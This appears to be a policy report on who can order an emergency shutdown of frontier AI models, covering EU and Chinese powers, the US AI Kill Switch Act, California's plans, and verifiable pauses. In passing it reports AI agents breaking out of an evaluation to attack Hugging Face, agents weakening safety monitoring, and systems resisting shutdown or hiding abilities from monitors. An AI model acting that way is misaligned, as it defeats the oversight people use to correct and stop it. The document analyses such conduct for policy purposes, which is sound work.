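As of December 2026, it is still mainly the company running a frontier model that decides whether to shut it down in an emergency. No American law explicitly lets an official order a shutdown, though a bill in Congress and recommendations in California would change that. The European Union and China can make companies withdraw AI services from the public, but these powers mostly don't apply to models that companies use only for their own research.

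| Measure | Who could order a stop | Trigger | Review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Breach of the Act, or a serious systemic risk | EU courts | Law |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Regulators | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | Administrative appeal or lawsuit | Law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | US Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | The secretary, then a federal appeals court | Bill |
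| California's November 2026 plan | State officials | An emergency in which a company refuses to act | Depends on the legislation | Recommendations |
| California's SB 1047 | The developer | Conditions the developer sets in advance | None before a shutdown | Vetoed in 2024 |

### Powers that already exist

The United States came closest to shutting down a frontier model in June 2026, when it issued an export-control order and Anthropic then cut off every user of two models. Export law governs what foreigners may receive, not whether a model is safe to run, so it would be a poor way to stop an agent doing damage from inside an American company.

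Older emergency powers don't fit much better. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Federal energy law lets the energy secretary give orders to protect the power grid in an emergency. Congress didn't write either law with AI in mind, and a company could argue in court that a rogue agent isn't a threat of war, or that cutting off a data centre doesn't protect the grid. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks, can issue emergency directives to federal agencies but not to private companies.

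The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to stop it without an official's order. The system's maker must include a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that interrupts the system and leaves it in a safe state. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, for most of these systems until December 2027 at the latest.

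Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model, the kind behind most chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. But withdrawing a model from the European market wouldn't stop it from running in a Californian data centre, and the Act largely exempts research on models before their release.

Chinese regulators have a similar power, with a similar gap. Under rules from 2023, they can suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. The rules don't apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

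Companies have also made voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to decide how much risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. This is closer to a promise to pause than to a kill switch, as some news reports described it. Each company sets its own limits, and no one can enforce them.

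### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the most detailed American shutdown power so far. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system they offer to others, if developing that system took more than $100 million of computing power. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year.

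The companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all or particular users, and shut it down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the people who depend on it to an earlier version.

To issue an emergency order, the secretary would act through the head of CISA and consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. They would first have to determine that one of these "covered incidents" had occurred:

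- The system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The secretary's response would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. This partly meets Clark's call for switches that outsiders can verify, but the verification would happen only after an emergency. The bill doesn't require companies to test their switches beforehand. A technical defect wouldn't count as a violation if the company fixed it within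 30 days of discovering it, so a company could avoid a fine even if it first discovered during an emergency that its switch was broken.

The maximum fine for ignoring an order is $20 million a day, or $600 million for 30 days, which is more than a year's revenue for the smallest company the bill covers. A much larger company might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a few days than to cut off its customers.

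A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The order would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered, and the bill sets no date for it to end.

The bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. In August, Congressman Ted Lieu's office was pressing Congress to pass it within the year, but Hall reported in mid-September that it was still in committee. If Congress hasn't passed the bill when its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

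### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement, Senate Bill 1047, two years before the House bill. Before training one of the most expensive models, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy and modified version of the model under the developer's control. The developer would have had to describe in advance when it would do this, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a way to shut off the machines a customer was renting.

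Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to order a shutdown, but state officials could not have ordered one themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of their uses.

Newsom returned to the idea after the AI incidents of summer 2026. On 18 September, he signed an executive order that gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The agencies had to work out how to require a kill switch, how independent experts could check companies' safety claims, and which loss-of-control incidents companies should have to report. The order didn't require any company to install a switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

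The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced measures on 18 November that would require companies to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models and allow the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement without an emergency, as a form of pacing.

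According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Companies would also have to show that they could shut down their models, and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to enact "real shutdown authority". A California law would cover many of the leading companies, because they are based there, but the state might find it harder to order the shutdown of a data centre in Texas.

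### Other bills in Congress, and Britain's refusal

Feldgoise and colleagues list two more proposals in Congress to require kill switches, Senate bill 5417 and legislation from Representative Thomas Kean. They note that only some of the current proposals would let officials order a company to use its switch. Under the others, a company could choose not to stop its model even if it were able to.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three broader bills that would let the federal government block dangerous models. None of them is law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act would also create a federal regulator, but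 without binding safety standards.

Blocking a release could keep a dangerous model away from the public, but it wouldn't stop a system that is already running. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face while running on unreleased models. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act might be more useful in such a case, because they could see what was happening inside the company.

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports the argument that a switch would still leave Britain vulnerable to systems created in the United States. This is a reasonable objection to relying on a British switch for protection from every dangerous system, but a weaker objection to having one at all, since Britain could still use it to stop an agent running in a British data centre.

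### What the House bill leaves unclear

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* on the legal website Lawfare, criticise lawmakers' plans for kill switches as "dangerously unclear" about who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off, and when that would be justified. The House bill names a decision-maker, but the other two criticisms apply to it quite well.

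The bill might not cover an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face. It applies only to companies that offer "such technology" to others and earn their revenue from it, so a model used only inside a company might not be covered, even if the company sold other models. The bill also excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke out. Lawyers could argue that the test ended once the agents attacked another company, but that dispute could delay a shutdown in an emergency.

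The bill's list of required abilities includes stopping a model from running but, unlike SB 1047, doesn't mention training. "Shut down such technology" might cover training, but because agents can do damage then too, it would be safer for the bill to mention training explicitly.

Orders would also go only to companies that meet the revenue threshold. The medium-sized hacking firm in the scenario from Colgan and colleagues would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it, and the original developer couldn't stop the firm's adapted model. SB 1047's rule for computing clusters suited this case better, because the owner of the machines could have switched them off.

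It is also unclear when a shutdown would be justified, and summaries of the bill have added to the confusion. Under the bill, the secretary must determine that an incident has already occurred, but only one of the four kinds of incident requires any harm. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes a narrower power to act when a model causes catastrophic harm. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) refers to systems that *can* cause such harm, but the possibility of a catastrophe isn't enough under the bill.

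The agents that weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring in October would probably meet this test, because the bill's examples include a system that subverts monitoring. An agent that deleted the wrong files while pursuing a goal nobody gave it might also meet it. The response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a whole company over deleted files, but the secretary would decide what was proportionate, at least until a court reviewed the order.

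### How officials could misuse the power

These broad triggers could make political misuse easier. Agents at frontier companies sometimes do things nobody intended, so an official who wanted to target a particular company might not have to wait long for an incident. The president can also dismiss the secretary who makes the decision. An administration could threaten a company that had refused a government contract, or one whose chatbot gave unwelcome answers before an election. If the threat worked without a formal order, there would be no report to Congress and nothing for a court to review.

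Governments have used comparable powers for political purposes. Egypt cut off most of its internet access during mass protests in January 2011. China's rules on generative AI prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, so regulators can suspend a service for its political content.

Officials might also fail to order a shutdown when they should. The House bill would give the decision to a member of the president's cabinet, and Kuang reports that President Donald Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". A government that relied on a model for military or intelligence work would have another reason to leave it running.

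Giving a state the power to order a shutdown would create its own political problems. Newsom, whom Kuang describes as a likely presidential contender, has promoted California's plan by attacking Trump. If California ordered a shutdown and the federal government objected, a company might not know whom to obey, and the system could keep running while the dispute was in court.

### Limits on the power

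A narrower trigger would leave less room for misuse, but if officials could act only after ten deaths or $100 million in damage, they would often be too late. The condition in California's plan, that the company has refused to act, is better. It would give officials less reason to interfere with a company already dealing with an incident. The law would need to set a deadline for responding, because a company that kept promising to investigate would in practice be refusing to act.

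A time limit on shutdown orders would protect companies even if the trigger was badly written. For example, an order could end after three days unless a judge extended it. A mistaken order would then end if nobody acted, whereas under the House bill it would continue. If the danger was real, officials would have three days to gather evidence for an extension. The main risk is that they would need longer, since METR expects a full investigation of a serious incident to take weeks or months. The judge should therefore only have to decide whether the danger is likely to continue, not what caused it.

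Court review is most useful if someone other than the original decision-maker can act quickly. American aviation law has almost the same deadlines as the House bill. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends a pilot's or airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to dispute that there is an emergency. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, must answer within five days and can put the suspension on hold. Under the House bill, by contrast, the secretary would review their own order. Congress could fix this by giving the first review to a judge or an independent board.

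A judge or board would also need independent technical advice. The House bill requires the secretary to consult two other senior officials, who also work for the president, but nobody outside the government. The company knows more about its system than anyone else, but it has a financial interest in the decision.

Outside auditors could help, though they may depend on the companies too. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies to keep working with them. California's advisers recommend that the state consider assigning auditors itself, so companies can't choose who checks them. In September, the state was considering having independent assessors work inside frontier companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive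 order* (2026). Assessors who already knew a company's systems could advise officials within hours, without the days a newly appointed expert might need to learn them.

The time limit is probably the easiest of these protections to add and the hardest to evade. Officials can interpret "emergency" broadly or choose advisers who agree with them, but a limit of three days is hard to reinterpret.

### Company, regulator or automatic rule

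Even a well-designed government power would usually be too slow for the first response. Under the House bill, a company would have 15 days to report an incident. California's 48 hours would be a large improvement, but an agent can do serious damage in minutes. The three ways of ordering a shutdown have different strengths:

| | Company | Regulator | Automatic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes, once staff know about the problem | Hours or days, unless officials are already involved | Seconds |
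| Information | Detailed, but mostly about its own systems | Depends on companies' reports, but can cover several companies | Only what the monitor measures |
| Reach | Its own systems and accounts | Every company the law covers | Whatever the rule's designers connected it to |
| Likely mistake | Waiting too long to protect its business | Acting late, or for political reasons | Stopping harmless work, or missing an unfamiliar danger |

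In the earlier example of 200 agents working overnight, the engineer halted all 200 half an hour after a monitor flagged twelve of them. An automatic rule could have stopped the twelve at once, leaving the engineer to decide about the other 188. A regulator would have needed to act only if the company had left the agents running or the outside cloud provider had refused to switch off the rented machines.

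That is a good argument for California's approach, in which the government steps in when a company won't act. Officials would also be needed if the same danger appeared at several companies at once, since no company can give orders to its competitors. But officials would still depend on private companies to carry out the orders, as DW notes about the House bill. The power to fine a company doesn't help much if the company doesn't know where its agents are.

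A regulator could also approve an automatic rule in advance, like the rules that halt trading on American stock exchanges. Officials would choose the trigger before they knew which company it would affect, so they would find it harder to use the rule against a political opponent. This works only for dangers that a machine can measure clearly, such as an agent connecting to a forbidden network. A rule for an agent that seems to be deceiving its operators would be much harder to write.

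Someone must also decide when the system can restart, and the House bill sets no criteria for that decision. A company may restart too soon, as OpenAI did with its evaluations in July, especially if it is losing customers. An official may wait too long, because people will blame the official for a second incident but may never notice the harm from a longer shutdown. A law could require the company to show that it had removed the cause of the incident, and require the official to accept or reject that evidence by a fixed date.

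## Would a shutdown help if competitors carried on, and what are the alternatives?

An emergency shutdown that ends a harmful event helps even if every other company carries on. For example, if a company's agents are breaking into a hospital's computers, stopping them protects the hospital. But the value of a halt meant to slow automated research depends on what competitors do next.

A company acting alone can't delay the frontier of AI by more than its own lead, unless its rivals were relying on its work. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its closest rival and halts its research for six months. The rival catches up after three months and then takes the lead. The most advanced AI arrives three months later than it would have, and it may come from a less careful company.

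When Anthropic loosened its own safety rules, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026). That is slightly too strong. A three-month pause might be useful, and a company can't have a training accident while it isn't training.

### When would two rivals both stop?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. In this invented example, companies A and B each decide whether to halt automated research. The scores show how good each result is for each company, counting its profits and its share of any harm.

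| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A continues** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B halts, A gets 6 by continuing and 5 by halting. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and nothing by halting. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both continue and get 2 each, although they would get 5 each if both halted.

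Now suppose they agree to halt, and each will restart at once if it catches the other cheating. If d is the chance of catching a cheat, continuing in secret is worth:

6 × (1 − d) + 2 × d = 6 − 4d

This is less than 5 if d is above 25%, so the companies could keep the agreement even if they missed most cheating. But if a secret lead were worth 20 instead of 6, they would need to catch more than 83% of cheating. This is a serious problem for an agreement on automated research, because a company that expects its lead to grow by itself has much more to gain from cheating.

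A company might also fear the technology too much to want to race ahead alone. If continuing while the other halts were worth only 4, each company would halt as long as it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Neither would then be tempted to cheat, but each would still want proof that the other had stopped.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic took a similar position in June 2026. It said it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did so too, but warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

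Anthropic's main worry was detection, because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos." Satellites can photograph both silos and data centres. A silo has one purpose, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify limits on complex technology, but noted that such systems took decades to build. A credible pause would also need rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

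The statement requires little of Anthropic for now, because nobody has built the verification it depends on. "We expect that we would" is also weaker than a promise. The company's chief executive has since sounded less willing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Undesirable" suggests that better verification alone might not change his mind, though he could oppose a pause today and still want the option of one.

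### How could anyone check?

IFP describes several ways to check how other companies and countries use their computing power. Most are meant to show whether someone has broken an agreement without revealing trade secrets.

| Method | How it works | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Sales and delivery records show who has large numbers of chips | Smuggled chips don't appear in them |
| Power meters | Patterns in electricity use suggest what kind of work a data centre is doing | An operator could disguise one kind of work as another |
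| Features built into chips | The chip itself confirms facts about how it is being used | The owner has physical access and could tamper with it |
| Spot checks | Inspectors' software reruns a small sample of jobs and compares the results | It can only sample jobs that the operator has declared |
| AI inspectors | An AI system reads confidential records, reports whether the agreement was kept, and then has its memory wiped | Both sides have to trust the same AI system |

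Spot checks can be effective even if they are rare. If 1% of a company's jobs break the agreement and inspectors rerun 300 chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of including at least one forbidden job. But inspectors can't check jobs in a data centre they don't know about, so IFP wants intelligence agencies to look for undeclared sites with satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales. The search is easier because few companies make advanced chips. Goldstein (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that nobody could enforce a pause without monitoring the chip supply chain, which depends heavily on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

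None of these technologies is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to use cruder methods, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. IFP warns that "pacing" could then become a euphemism for pausing, since nobody could check compliance with a narrower limit.

One of IFP's proposals is a contest to test how well the methods work. Teams would receive small clusters of chips, make mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. The results would give a rough estimate of d, the chance of catching a cheat, which nobody knows yet.

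Limits on automated research would be harder to verify than limits on large training runs. A frontier training run occupies many chips for months, while agents can do useful research through thousands of small experiments. Even a perfect record of those experiments might not show whether a person or an agent had designed them. Someone would probably have to be inside the company to find out.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

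In their July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", the AI company employees wanted an international effort, backed by the US government, to produce the tools for pacing AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were meant for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. Willison (2026) noted that the signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever, who leads the company Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, saying in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that AI development may one day accelerate so much "that the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement".

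The letter addresses the problem in the two-company example, which a kill switch at one company can't solve. But it commits nobody to slowing down, and people who disagree about almost everything else could sign it.

IFP found more support for the letter's claim about rapid automation than for its claim about serious risk. It concluded that whether the option to pace is a good response, as the letter's third claim holds, depends on what pacing means, and it proposed its own definition. Under this definition, experts would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips into safety research, defences for society, or wider use of existing AI.

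Under this definition, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Thresholds might also help people who disagree about the future to agree on a policy, because someone who doubts that AI will ever reach a threshold loses little by accepting a rule that applies only beyond it. The hard part is choosing the thresholds, and IFP leaves most of that to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

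### Making new models wait

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could hijack computers to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a personal forecast, and the July attack did little economic harm.

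The essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The evaluators could notice a company breaking its own rules, which a kill switch can't do. They could also check how companies use agents in research, which is the hardest part of an agreement to verify from outside.

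In November, Amodei added a "waiting period". A company that trained a much more capable model couldn't use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Without a wait, a new model could pass a hidden fault to its successor before anyone found it. A kill switch is little use against this, because there may be no warning sign to prompt anyone to use it. The waiting period gives people time to look for faults even if they don't suspect any.

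Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for its own models, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the shorter wait as a sign of investor pressure to keep up in the race. The two-company example would also lead us to expect a shorter wait, since a company that waits alone bears all the disadvantages of waiting. Fourteen days is enough to run many tests, but it may not be enough to investigate a serious incident fully.

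*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long these measures would delay AI development. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues.

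All these estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait are optimistic because Lifland assumes that it applies to every improvement, however small. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release ten small upgrades in a row and argue that none of them was significant. A good rule would base significance on the total improvement since the last model that went through a full wait.

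The two or three days' delay to Anthropic's next model may have been more useful than its length suggests. Amodei says it let the company move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The number doesn't show how serious the problems were, but security work done during a delay can reduce risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

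Lifland would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would avoid the problem OpenAI had in August, when restricting one model mostly shifted that model's chips to others. It might also be easier to verify, though inspectors would still have to tell research apart from work for customers.

### Preparing without slowing down

IFP's 23 recommendations would prepare the United States for pacing without starting it. They cover seven areas: openness about automated research, government expertise, guidelines for managing risk, verification, society's defences, the American lead in AI, and international cooperation. For example, CAISI would get at least $84 million a year and could place its staff inside AI companies.

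The proposals to strengthen society's defences deal best with attacks that use a model someone else controls, which a company cannot prevent by shutting down its own models. IFP proposes using AI to find and fix flaws in widely used software, having companies that make DNA to order screen their customers, and spending $80 million a year on detecting new diseases early. These measures would help whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or a downloaded copy, and most would be worth having even if AI research were never automated. But defences take time to build, and IFP is especially worried about biology, where it thinks AI will help attackers more quickly than it helps defenders.

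Some of the recommendations may conflict. IFP wants stricter controls on selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, so that the United States has a longer lead and more time to manage the risks. It also wants the two countries to develop guidelines together and prepare to verify compliance. China may be less willing to admit inspectors from a country that is trying to hold back its industry. But it might have little reason to negotiate if it expected to win the race anyway.

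Reporting duties would help with changes that are too gradual to set off an alarm. Suppose people review half of an agent's experiments in January, a quarter in June and almost none by December. No single day's change would justify a shutdown, but a regulator who saw the figures could step in before people had lost track of the research. IFP wants companies to publish such data, including how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones.

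IFP would keep most of this voluntary and make reporting compulsory only for things like incidents and risk management. This is a weakness because a company has the least reason to volunteer these figures when they look worst. One bill IFP discusses, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would go further and require a report if an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Even then, a report helps only if its recipients have the expertise and power to act.

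### Would the rules protect Anthropic?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that a leading company wants rules that will keep its competitors behind. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also pointed out that Anthropic's June report came days after the company reportedly filed to sell shares to the public.

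The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Compulsory tests, audits and resident evaluators would cost a small company a larger share of its budget, so they could protect Anthropic. The waiting period would instead mostly affect whichever company had just trained the most capable model, giving its rivals two or three months to catch up. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also says that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that following the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would probably have asked for the opposite on both points.

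Another objection is that Amodei shouldn't be the one to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and doubts that the industry should police itself. This is a good argument for having governments set the length of the wait and choose the evaluators, but it isn't an argument against waiting. Amodei also wants legislation, but until it exists, Anthropic chooses both the rule and how strictly to follow it.

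### Would China take the lead?

Many people fear that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will overtake them. Goldstein thinks that China is unlikely to join an agreement and that its interest in AI safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American advantage. Amodei shares part of this fear and gives it as a reason to reject a general pause.

How much the United States can slow down without falling behind depends on its lead. IFP estimated in August that Chinese models were about eight months behind. If a 60-to-90-day wait delayed American progress by 3.5 to 5 months, as in Lifland's longer estimate, it would use up roughly half of the lead. The China objection is therefore weak against a wait of this length, though it is strong against an American pause of several years. This assumes Chinese companies would keep their present speed. If they are learning partly from American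 models, as IFP believes, they would slow down somewhat too.

Lifland accepts that the lead is far too short for the slowdown needed, and concludes that the United States has to make a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that America is serious, then negotiate, and resume as slowly as the race allows if the talks fail. China could draw out the talks while it catches up, so the pause would need a deadline. There has been some progress since Goldstein wrote in June. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this falls far short of letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

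### What would a delay cost?

Slowing AI down would also delay its benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. IFP replies that a slowdown would leave existing models in use and could free chips to spread their benefits. But some cures may need models that don't exist yet.

Suppose a future model would lead to a treatment that saves 60,000 lives a year. A two-month delay would then result in 10,000 more deaths. That would be a terrible loss, but the delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed 100 million people by more than 0.01 percentage points. A ten-year delay would result in 600,000 more deaths and would have to reduce the chance by more than 0.6 percentage points. People who expect no disaster will reject both delays.

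The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) takes roughly that view. It notes that three years after an open letter called for a pause, humans are still around and American unemployment is only 4.3%. Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. But low unemployment is weak evidence that companies can control their agents, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a month after the article appeared.

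### Is anything short of a full halt enough?

Other critics think these proposals are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver needs to stop the car. Amodei's first essay seemed to suggest slowing to 50 km/h, and the 14-day wait looks more like slowing to 85.

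People who hold this view could call a kill switch false comfort, because a company might train a more dangerous model if it believes it could always turn the model off. This fear is reasonable, since a capable system might copy itself beyond the company's reach. The best protection is to forbid companies from using the switch as a reason to relax other precautions. Removing the switch wouldn't make companies more careful, and even after a full halt on development, they would need a way to stop the models already in use.

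The comparison also leaves out the other drivers. If one AI developer stops and the rest continue, one of them may still cause a disaster, which could hurt everyone. A full halt therefore needs the same verification as a slowdown, although a ban on all training would be easier to check than a limit on particular kinds of research.

Whether slowing down is enough depends largely on how quickly researchers can learn to make AI safe. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. Several waits of 60 to 90 days, together with other limits, might provide much of the time needed if Amodei is right, but would provide only a small part of it if Lifland is.
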